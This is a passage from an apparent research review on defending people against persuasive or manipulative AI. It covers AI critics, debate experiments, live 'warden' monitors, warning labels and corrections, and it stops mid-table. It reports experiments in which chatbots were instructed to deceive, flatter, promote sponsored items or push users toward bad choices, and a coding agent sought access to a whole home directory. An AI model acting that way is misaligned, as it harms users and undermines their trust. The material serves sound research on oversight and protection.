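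Citation errors were hard to catch unless the critic read the source. Skepthical caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics papers, while no other system caught more than 27%. Claude Code, a coding agent, could have downloaded the cited papers but never did. False alarms about citations are also hard to count. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a person marked 6 of 50 biomedical citations as pointing to the wrong paper. Two AI models each flagged five of those six, but one flagged 18 citations in total and the other flagged 11. The person wasn't a specialist, so some of the extra flags may have been correct.

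Omissions are even harder for AI critics to find. In Litvak's test, seven errors were missed by every system, and all seven were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged that it was missing. This is a serious weakness in a defence against persuasion, since a persuader like the furnace salesman can mislead people just by leaving things out.

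Zubeldia and colleagues left out questions about a study's importance, its originality and whether its experiments were adequate, because answers to these generally can't be scored as clearly right or wrong. The same is true of much of what a persuader says. A critic can look up a fund's fee, but whether the fund suits a cautious investor is partly a matter of judgement. A critic that catches 80% of planted errors in papers may therefore do much worse on a whole sales pitch.

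### What makes a criticism useful

Bianchi and colleagues' checker found a mistake on page 6 of one paper, which gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs. The checker quoted the sentence and gave the correct figure, about 0.3 million. A reader can look up the dataset to check which figure is right. CriticGPT likewise attached each comment to a quotation from the code. One comment, on a line meant to keep users inside a safe folder, explained that a folder with a similar name could get past the check and suggested a more secure function.

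A generic objection, such as "the evidence may not apply to everyone", can be true and well written but still give the listener very little information, because it applies to sound studies as well as flawed ones. Xi and colleagues cite earlier research that found many superficial, "paper-unspecific" criticisms in AI reviews.

Specific criticisms can also be wrong, as the rejected mathematical flags were, but they are easier to check. A critique assistant could therefore be allowed to object only when it quotes the claim it disputes and states what would settle the dispute. This rule would remove many generic objections, but it would also block correct warnings about bad answers when the assistant can't explain what is wrong.

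## Do people judge more accurately after hearing two AI systems argue?

A critic that finds real flaws is useful only if its criticism helps the reader reach a better answer. Researchers have tested this mostly with debates, where the critic also defends its own answer.

### How the experiments work

The researchers start with a question whose answer they know and pair the right answer with a plausible wrong one. They assign one debater to argue for each answer. In most versions, the judge first says which answer seems right and how confident they are. The debaters then write opening arguments at the same time and reply to each other in later rounds. Finally, the judge chooses an answer and the researchers check whether it is right.

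In consultancy, the lone speaker argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%, the same as guessing. The consultant often gets twice as many words as each debater so that judges read about the same amount in both conditions.

### Short debates that didn't help

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with up to three short extracts from the story. Judges had 90 seconds to look at the arguments, the extracts and the full story before answering. Sam Bowman, whose group ran the study, described reading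 time as a stand-in for expertise.

Judges were more accurate with the extracts than with the story alone, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further. Judges who said in a survey afterwards that they had read the arguments were no more accurate than those who said they had ignored them.

The writers had worked independently, so neither had rebutted the other's argument. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, and gave 16 carefully selected judges up to five minutes for each judgement. When judges saw only the story and extracts, they chose the right answer 74.8% of the time and the wrong one 17.5% of the time, and otherwise abstained. When they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time.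 This difference could easily be due to chance. When the researchers changed the payments so that judges should answer only if they were at least 75% sure, judges gave wrong answers about 13% of the time with or without the arguments.

### Hiding the story from the judge

These judges could look at the story themselves, so the debaters had less to tell them. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge. The debaters could read all of it and show the judge quotations, which the software highlighted to confirm they were genuine. Because the stories were fiction, judges could hardly know the answer in advance. In 91% of debates, their starting confidence was between 45% and 55%.

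Judges decided when to stop, and received a score of

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability they finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they asked for another round. Someone who said 50% immediately would score −1. After two extra rounds, a judge who gave the right answer 90% would score about −0.25, while one who gave it 10% would score about −3.4. This made confident mistakes expensive.

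Most of the 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, came from New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of debates between humans and 74% of consultancies with a human. When GPT-4 argued, they were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, with no detectable difference between the two. Human debate was the only condition in which judges' average score was higher than the −1 they would have got by saying 50% at the start and stopping.

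GPT-4 was bad at convincing judges of wrong answers, which partly explains its results. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. But when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. It also debated poorly, and about a third of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. These findings are from 2023 and are weak evidence about the much more persuasive models available now.

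In the human conditions, judges' mistakes had different causes in consultancy and debate. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. A debate opponent can supply that evidence, but in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater didn't use important evidence. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could reply to the other.

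A year later, AI debaters did much better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that couldn't see the story picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies and 60% with no help. Being able to question the debaters didn't change the judges' accuracy.

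Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the speakers were, this time with an AI model as the judge. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because they improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. This is encouraging for critique assistants because it suggests that an opponent becomes more valuable as persuaders improve. However, the study measured accuracy in debates between two copies of the same model, so the opponent was always as good as the persuader.

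### Did the arguments help, or the quotations?

A judge who can't read the story will benefit from almost any relevant passage. The gains in these experiments may therefore have come from the passages the debaters found rather than from their arguments.

Khan and colleagues found that an AI judge was most accurate when debaters could only show quotations, less accurate when they could also argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Any prose helped the debater with the wrong answer. This fits Parrish and colleagues' finding that people benefited from extracts but not from arguments.

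But the amount of evidence can't be the whole explanation. Michael and colleagues' human consultants quoted slightly more text per round than the two human debaters did together, yet their judges were less accurate. A dishonest consultant can leave out the passages that would expose him, while an opposing debater has a strong incentive to quote them. Arnesen and colleagues also ran one-round debates, which look to the judge exactly like two unopposed speeches. Judges were still more accurate when the speeches came from models trained to win debates, so training against an opponent may improve a model's arguments even when nobody replies to them.

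A tool that finds the best passages for each answer might still provide much of the benefit of a debate, but the listener would need to be able to trust those passages. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right.

### Judges who already have opinions

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues used 121 claims about COVID-19 rather than the plot of an obscure science fiction story, which few people have strong feelings about. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the pandemic and 34 sceptics. Both groups judged claims after three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, which had reference sources and cited them in its arguments.

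| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. Its advantage over consultancy was much larger for mainstream judges (15 points) than for sceptics (5 points, which could be chance), but only because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate. When the consultant argued against a judge's correct initial answer, mainstream judges kept that answer only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics.

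The two groups started with nearly the same accuracy, so sceptics' general views didn't make them much less accurate on these claims. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical masks, which someone can get right or wrong whether or not they believe in masks. The study therefore doesn't show that debate can overcome a belief that strongly favours the wrong answer.

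The results can also be used to work out when a debate is better than a single adviser. Judges ended up with the right answer in 84% of sessions where the consultant argued for it, and in 37% of sessions where the consultant argued against it. If an adviser is right with probability q, and people respond to it as they did here, their accuracy will be

0.84q + 0.37(1 − q)

People who listen to a single adviser match debate's 70% accuracy when the adviser is right about 70% of the time. If it is right more often, they would do better listening to it alone than hearing a debate in which someone always argues for the wrong answer. They would probably do better still if they learned that the adviser was reliable.

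### Stronger debaters and no hidden text

The most recent study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026), used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Copies of the model debated 100 pairs of statements about science and technology, and the experiments had 507 human participants.

Participants first chose between two general statements, such as that humans have or haven't built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific ones. Here, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. In the debate, one copy of Claude pointed out that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976. The other argued that a country can't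 ban something that doesn't functionally exist. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Participants weren't allowed to look anything up, and each judged only one debate, so they had no chance to learn how the format worked.

| What participants did | Accuracy before | Accuracy after debate or consultancy | Accuracy after discussion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Talked to a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
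| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |

The main result is that accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who only read a debate, a statistically significant increase. But they started below 50%, so their accuracy might have risen even if they had guessed at random the second time. Their final accuracy wasn't clearly better than guessing either, because 92 random guesses would do at least as well about 9% of the time.

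The way people changed their minds is better evidence that debate helped. Of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer, 19 (35%) switched to the right one, while only four (11%) of the 38 who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one. In consultancy, people abandoned right answers about as often as wrong ones (44% and 41%).

The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate, though. Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before discussing it, and they improved by only 11 and 4 points. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of about 10 points.

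Accuracy rose more with debate among people whose general belief was false (from 20.0% to 44.4%) than among people whose general belief was true (from 61.7% to 70.2%). Neither change was statistically significant by itself, and people who started with a false belief were still wrong more often than right.

Consultancy made people more confident but not more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 in debate. After a debate, people's confidence was at least somewhat informative about their accuracy. Those who were at least 85% confident after reading a debate, either alone or before a discussion with other people, were right 75% of the time.

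Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate on one question helps people answer a related one. For example, people who read the debate about the 1970s ban might then be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy on the new questions was 58.4%, which was not significantly better than chance. The researchers suggest that the benefit carried over, because accuracy was almost the same as when people answered the question they had seen debated. But the uncertainty range for that difference runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better on the new questions, which is too wide to tell whether the benefit carried over.

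**Voting panels.** The researchers then grouped participants who had read the same debate into panels of three and counted each panel's majority vote. The panels' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when more confident people's votes counted for more. These people never met, and voting itself may have added little. If each judge is right with probability p, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability

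3p² − 2p³

With individual accuracy of 58.6%, this gives about 63%, close to the panels' accuracy. Discussion didn't clearly improve on what people had concluded from the debate.

Debate was less reliable for weaker AI models acting as judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had less room to improve. Khan and colleagues' AI judges, which had no access to the hidden story, had improved from 48% to 76%.

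Panels of AI judges didn't reliably fix this. Increasing the panels from three judges to seven made no clear difference, and forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. When copies of the same model discussed a debate, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Discussion did help panels of seven that mixed models and personas. A critique assistant that lets a small model read the debate and announce the winner would need its own testing, because the results for people don't carry over to it.

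### Why the results differ

| Study | Who argued | What judges could see of the source | Accuracy without arguments | After consultancy | After debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Human writers | The story, for up to five minutes | 75% | Not tested | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues | Human debaters | Verified quotations | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Verified quotations | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
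| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Verified quotations | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Cited evidence | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nothing | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |

Hidden information explains most of the high scores. When judges couldn't see the story, even consultancy raised their accuracy by 18 points or more, because a consultant had to reveal some of it. Consultancy didn't improve accuracy when no story was hidden. Debate still beat consultancy by about nine or ten points in four of the five comparisons, whether or not text was hidden. Carro and colleagues' two groups started ten points apart, so their nine-point gap is only a rough estimate of debate's advantage.

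Information hidden from the judge seems to matter more when the judge is an AI. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when no information was hidden. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at recognising right answers.

Length probably matters less than the early failures suggested. Carro and colleagues' debates were at most 600 words and still helped people, and Khan and colleagues' AI judges did best after one or two rounds. A likelier explanation for Parrish and colleagues' results is that their judges could read the extracts and search the story, so they had less to learn from the arguments. Someone who can easily check a persuader's claims may also gain little from a debate.

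The debaters' skill probably explains why GPT-4 failed in 2023 while later models succeeded. As a consultant, GPT-4 wasn't good enough at misleading people for an opponent to help much, and it debated too poorly to be a good opponent.

Debate helped people judge more accurately despite their prior beliefs in both studies that measured those beliefs. But Carro and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and exascale computers. People may give up mistaken beliefs about these subjects more readily than mistaken beliefs about immigration.

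### What these experiments leave out

None of these studies asked people to judge a question about values. Carro and colleagues explain that if a question has no right answer, they can measure whether a debate changed people's minds but not whether it improved their judgement. Many of the policy proposals that AI systems argued for in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments depend partly on values, so findings about debates on factual questions may not apply to them.

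The judges also had to consider both sides as part of their job. A customer talking to a chatbot can ignore the critic. Some of Parrish and colleagues' judges ignored the arguments even when they were paid for right answers.

In every study, the researchers chose the question and the two possible answers. Carro and colleagues note that their results therefore describe typical claims, and that debate might do worse on the claims a dishonest persuader would choose. A real persuader can also choose what to talk about. The broker in the fund experiment could spend the whole conversation on Harbor's guaranteed minimum payoff and say only true things about it. If the critic argued only about those claims, the customer could judge all of them correctly and still buy the wrong fund.

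## Do live warnings protect people from an AI that is steering them?

A *warden* is a critic that watches the whole conversation and sends the user private warnings. It can raise topics the persuader leaves out. For example, before the customer buys, it can remind her that Anchor pays more on average.

### The warden experiment

Wachowiak and colleagues tested wardens with 120 people, who each made four decisions after talking them over with an AI system. The AI system had a hidden goal in two of the conversations, chosen at random, and gave honest help with the same kind of task in the other two. Each participant had a warden either in all four conversations or in none.

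The first decision was the choice between investment funds. In the second, participants chose which of two candidates to hire, and the manipulative consultant favoured the weaker one. In the third, they set up a website with a coding agent that tried to access their whole home directory, the folder that holds a user's personal files. In the fourth, they chose between a bold and a safe business plan to present to a board, and a manipulative colleague pushed the bold one even though the figures suggested it might pay less.

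The persuader was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model with no special training for the job. After each of the persuader's messages, the warden could send a note with two or three sentences and one suggested action. Its instructions were to look for signs such as false urgency, guilt and suspicious claims, and to stay silent if its concerns were speculative.

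Users made the decision a manipulative AI was steering them toward 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The AI's success rate fell by 45 percentage points in the investment task, 39 in the file-access task and 38 in the board task. It fell by only 19 points in the hiring task, which could be due to chance. Without a warden, manipulation worked about as well in hiring as in the other tasks, so the warnings seem to have been less effective there. One possible reason is that a user can check a fund's expected value or the name of a folder, but choosing the better candidate is partly a matter of opinion.

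The 65.4% includes people who would have chosen the persuader's option anyway, and we can't tell how many because everyone in the study talked to an AI system before deciding. The 35-point gap between people with and without a warden is therefore a better measure of the warden's effect.

In one correct warning, the warden wrote that the coding agent's request "grants broad access to all your personal files under that directory". The user could confirm this by looking at the folder. In a mistaken one, it flagged an honest hiring consultant for "introducing new doubts about your chosen candidate (Jordan) immediately after you expressed a preference". But an honest consultant who sees a problem with Jordan should raise it at that point.

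### What a warden costs when most assistants are honest

When the AI system was honest, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often than people without one. The problem was worst in hiring and investment. In hiring, the warden often mistook a discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In investment, it treated an honest broker's focus on average returns as possible manipulation, and reinforced some users' existing preference for avoiding the worst outcome.

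The false alarms did less harm in the other two tasks. People who refused the coding agent access to a folder usually offered something narrower, such as uploading the one file it needed. In the board task, people with a warden chose the better plan more often even when their colleague was honest.

Half of the AI systems in this experiment were manipulative, and the share in ordinary life is probably much lower. If m is the share of conversations with a manipulative AI, and people respond as they did in the study, a warden changes the number of good decisions per 100 conversations by

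35.0m − 8.6(1 − m)

This is zero when m is 8.6/43.6, or about 20%. For 1,000 conversations, the totals are:

| Share of conversations that are manipulative | Bad decisions prevented | Good decisions lost | Net effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 175 | 43 | 132 more good decisions |
| 20% | 70 | 69 | About even |
| 10% | 35 | 77 | 42 fewer good decisions |
| 2% | 7 | 84 | 77 fewer good decisions |

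By this count, someone who always leaves the warden on will make worse decisions overall unless at least one conversation in five is manipulative. But the count weights all mistakes equally, and giving a stranger's software access to every personal file is much worse than uploading one file by hand. If each bad decision the warden prevents would have done ten times as much harm as losing a good one, the break-even point falls to about 2.4% of conversations.

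The 8.6-point cost is also a rough estimate, because it comes from only 240 honest conversations, split between people with and without a warden.

A better warden would change this trade-off. In simulations where AI models played the users, the warden sent a little over twice as many high-risk warnings in manipulative conversations as in honest ones. A warning is therefore only a weak sign of manipulation, and the warden could be made much more accurate. Wachowiak and colleagues plan to reduce false alarms with better prompts or extra training.

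### A general warning before the conversation

The simplest alternative is a paragraph that everyone reads in advance. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* tested one explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue.

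In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The AI argued against each person's starting view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle of the scale. Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48%. The warden reduced manipulative AI systems' success rate by a similar proportion (54%), but that figure is for people's decisions rather than their opinions.

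The 48% depends on how the researchers averaged their results. People who saw no warning moved by an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the warnings reduced that by 2.1 points, or about a quarter. But some of the 8.4 points probably had nothing to do with persuasion, since people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again. If so, the warnings removed more than a quarter of the real persuasion.

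The second experiment also tested whether disclosing the AI's motive helps. One group read only the general warning, and another was also told which answer the AI had been instructed to argue for. The general warning reduced the change in views by 3.2 points and the version with the motive by 3.5, so adding the motive made no detectable difference. Similarly, *Just the Facts* found that announcing an AI's persuasive intent did little to stop it changing people's minds about conspiracy theories. Explaining how AI systems mislead people may be more useful than saying that this one is trying to, but no experiment here tested disclosing the motive without the explanation.

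The warnings didn't detectably reduce people's general trust in AI, which is reassuring. But this doesn't show that people would still listen to an AI that was right, because every AI in these experiments had instructions to persuade. A general warning is the same whether or not the AI is honest, so it can only improve decisions if it helps people distinguish honest AIs from dishonest ones.

### Labels that stay on the screen

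The two experiments that kept a label in view during the conversation found little benefit. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers each choose a book to receive. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". Readers chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time when a search engine moved these books up its results, and 61.2% of the time when a chatbot had instructions to promote them. The chatbots ran on five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

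Another group learned in advance that the chatbot would promote some books, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each one. They still chose a sponsored book 55.5% of the time, and the drop from 61.2% could be due to chance.

These readers may not have made a mistake, though. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others, and the label gave nobody a reason to expect a bad book. A warden's note, by contrast, can explain what is wrong with the option the persuader is pushing.

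Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warning labels as a defence against flattery. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, instructed to treat the person's behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". Another version added that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

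Both banners made people trust the chatbot slightly less and made them less likely to want to use it again. But people who saw them remained about as convinced that they had been in the right, and were no more willing to apologise or make amends. The study can't rule out a small effect on how right people felt. A third banner, which said only that the chatbot was an AI, had no detectable effect on anything the study measured. Ibrahim and colleagues note that lawmakers are considering warning labels for AI systems, particularly to protect minors.

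General warnings may work better against political arguments than against flattery because the AI in the political experiments usually disagreed with the user. A user who distrusts an AI that disagrees with them can keep their own view, but one who distrusts a flattering AI has to consider that they behaved badly, and the warning banner doesn't help them work out how.

### Naming the tactic as it happens

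In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface that points out manipulative tactics in each of a chatbot's replies. In their experiment, 488 people asked the chatbot for advice on a topic they were unsure about. The chatbot ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and had a hidden, harmful goal, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk choices.

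About half of the participants used the interface, called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply showed whether the pressure was emotional, cognitive or social. Users could click on a reply to highlight the manipulative phrase and see the tactic's name, its possible effect on them and the hidden goal it might serve. They could also open a summary of the whole conversation.

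Before and after the chat, participants rated how true they thought a statement was, from 0 to 100. They moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, or 78% less. Their intention to follow at least some of the advice was also lower with DISARM, at 3.2 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.2 without it. Smith and colleagues didn't measure actual decisions, so it is unclear whether people would have acted differently.

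The researchers also classified all 1,927 messages that DISARM users sent. Some messages fell into more than one category.

| What the user did | Share of messages | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continued without resisting | 40.5% | Thanked the chatbot for a helpful idea |
| Disputed the advice itself | 28.4% | Asked for citations |
| Tried to change how the chatbot responded | 24.0% | Asked what the other options were |
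| Expressed doubt, unease or anger | 7.0% | Said they weren't sure they believed it |
| Challenged the chatbot's motives | 4.6% | Asked whether it was manipulating them |

So even when labels pointed out the chatbot's hidden goals, people rarely confronted it about them. The 40.5% includes messages from before the first notice, when people had less reason to resist. The researchers didn't classify messages from the group without DISARM, so we can't tell from the table whether the labels changed how people talked to the chatbot.

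People who more often continued without resisting also moved further towards the chatbot's goal (r = 0.28). Disputing the advice was associated with slightly less movement, while challenging the chatbot's motives was not clearly related to the direction people moved. But people who were harder to persuade may have argued more, so this doesn't show that arguing protects anyone.

The 78% reduction is probably more than a real product could achieve, because DISARM didn't have to detect anything. The chatbot chose a tactic before writing each reply, and the interface took its labels from that plan. Smith and colleagues had first tried using a language model to identify the tactics from the text alone, but its labels matched those of two human annotators little more often than chance. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other. The experiment also had no honest chatbot, so it can't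 show how often a real detector would tag good advice, or how users would respond if it did.

### Correcting the record afterwards

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) compared warnings given before people read a misleading article with warnings given afterwards, in two experiments with a total of 1,223 participants. The article, written mostly by ChatGPT using the 2022 model GPT-3.5, argued for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. Participants then rated their agreement with statements about the theory, and other questions measured their trust in AI-generated information.

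In the first experiment, some people read a passage before the article that explained why AI-generated text can be biased or false. They trusted AI-generated information less as a result, but the article influenced them about as much as it influenced people who hadn't read the passage. Others saw ChatGPT's standard disclaimer, after the article, that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. The disclaimer had no detectable effect on people's trust or on how much the article influenced them.

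The second experiment used a new article with invented experts and statistics, and a longer advance passage that described these tricks. It also tested a 77-word correction after the article. The correction said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarised the main criticisms of the theory. It modestly reduced the article's influence (by 0.36 standard deviations). The advance passage appeared to have a smaller effect (0.25), which could be due to chance. The difference between the two was also well within the range of chance, so this isn't good evidence that correcting the article worked better than discrediting its source.

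People who got both the advance passage and the correction were less influenced than people who got only one. Their answers weren't detectably different from those of people who had never read the misleading arguments. Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers of the advance passage had become suspicious but didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with the article until the correction explained it.

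Corrections may do less once someone has made a choice. Salvi and colleagues let readers swap the book they had chosen for $1, then offered the swap again after revealing which books were sponsored. About a third had kept their book the first time. After the reveal, that share fell by about five percentage points among people whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, even though changing their minds was easy. A real customer might have to go to more trouble, such as returning a book or selling a fund.

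### When to warn, and what to say

| Protection | Timing | What it tells people | Effect on beliefs or choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-literacy warning | Before | AI can be one-sided and may be trying to persuade | Change in political views roughly halved |
| Discrediting the source | Before | AI-generated text can be biased or invented | No clear effect on its own |
| "Sponsored" labels with a warning | Before and during | Which books the chatbot is promoting | No clear effect |
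| Flattery banner | During | The chatbot may agree when the user is wrong | No clear effect |
| Tactic labels | During | Which tactic and hidden goal are behind a reply | 78% less movement towards the chatbot's goal |
| Warden | During | What looks wrong in this conversation, and what to do | Manipulation succeeded 30% of the time instead of 65% |
| Disclaimer | After | ChatGPT can make mistakes | No detectable effect |
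| Correction | After | The article is misleading, and why critics reject the theory | Modest reduction in influence |

Only the warden experiment also tested an honest AI, so the false-alarm costs of the other protections are unknown.

None of these experiments varied the timing of a warning while keeping its content the same. The flattery banner and the tactic labels were both on screen during the conversation, but only the labels clearly reduced the chatbot's influence, which suggests that content matters more than timing. Similarly, in Wachowiak and colleagues' simulations, manipulation succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the warden could explain its concerns than when it could only send a fixed notice of risk. But the simulated users followed advice much more closely than people did, so the difference may be smaller for real users.

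A general caution is still worth giving before political conversations, since it takes almost no effort and seems to help. Naming a tactic gives the user more information, but honest advisers can also express urgency or raise doubts, and detectors can't yet identify tactics reliably. A specific rebuttal, such as the fund's expected value or the name of the folder, gives the user something to check.

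Timing matters most when a decision is hard to undo. A warden could wait until just before the user grants access to files or transfers money, then warn them if it can identify a specific problem. This should reduce false alarms in ordinary conversations, though the persuader may already have changed the user's mind by then. A short general warning at the start might help with that, as the advance passage did when Spearing and colleagues combined it with a correction.

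## Do people weigh the criticism, or trust the critic?

A customer who turns down Harbor after reading the warden's note may have compared the two funds' average payoffs, or may simply have believed the warden. Her decision is the same either way. But when the critic is wrong, someone who weighs the arguments rejects the criticism, while someone who defers to the critic still follows it.

### How to tell the two apart

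Suppose a critic says whether each of 100 claims is true, and is right about 80 of them. A user judging alone is right about 60% of the claims, and is equally accurate on the claims the critic gets right and the ones it gets wrong. The table shows what might happen if two such users read the critic's opinions, and one defers to the critic while the other weighs what it says.

| | Agrees with the critic when it is right (80 claims) | Agrees with the critic when it is wrong (20 claims) | Correct judgements out of 100 |
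| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judging alone | 48 | 8 | 60 |
| Deferring | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| Weighing | 60 | 6 | 74 |

Both users gain 14 points of accuracy, so measuring accuracy alone would make the critic look equally useful to them. But the deferring user follows the critic 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. She now tells its right opinions from its wrong ones less well than she did alone, when her own judgement matched 60% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The weighing user accepts 75% of the right opinions and 30% of the wrong ones.

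In general, if the critic is right with probability c, and a user follows it with probability f when it is right and g when it is wrong, her accuracy is

cf + (1 − c)(1 − g)

and f − g measures how well she discriminates. A reliable critic can hide poor discrimination. If this critic were right only half the time, the deferring user's accuracy would fall to 50%, but the weighing user would still be right 72.5% of the time.

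A test therefore has to include cases where the critic is wrong. It also needs a group without a critic, since people may reject a bad criticism only because they already knew the answer.

### Verdicts, explanations and evidence

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) ran a test like this at Google DeepMind, described in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They paid crowd workers to judge whether sentences from Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. The workers could search the web, and most also had help from an AI assistant. For each sentence, the assistant had collected search results, picked out quotations, reasoned about the claims and reached a verdict. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of this material or none of it.

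The results below cover the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. Its verdict was right for only 60.5% of them, so following it without checking was a bad strategy.

| What people saw | Effect when the assistant was right | Effect when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search results and selected quotations | More accurate | No detectable effect |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
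| Verdict and confidence score | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Verdict alone | More accurate | No clear effect |
| Search results alone | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Debate between two opposing outputs | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

People over-relied on the assistant when its verdict came with reasoning or a confidence score. Those who saw quotations, reasoning and a verdict were right 86% of the time when the assistant was right, compared with 71% for people without help. But they did worse than people without help when the assistant was wrong, and their overall accuracy was not detectably better than that of people without help.

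Search results with selected quotations were the only kind of help that clearly raised overall accuracy. When the assistant's verdict was right, people's accuracy was 79.3% with the quotations and 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without help. People given the quotations never saw the verdict, so they couldn't follow it, but they still relied on the assistant to choose the quotations. Jain and colleagues note that the quotations may have been sound even when the verdict was wrong.

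In the debate condition, people saw one full output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it wasn't. The debate avoided over-reliance but didn't help people recognise when the assistant was right. They may have ignored it, since it was twice as long as the next longest form of help. The model also had no training in arguing both sides. Like Parrish and colleagues' judges, these workers could look things up without a debate. They may also have ignored the plain search results, which they could have found themselves.

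An explanation from a second AI can also give false reassurance. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The researchers made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group could read the whole article, another the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third an AI-written explanation.

The overall accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues report imply how many wrong answers each group caught:

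share caught = 1/2 + (accuracy − acceptance) / (2 × 0.3)

| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
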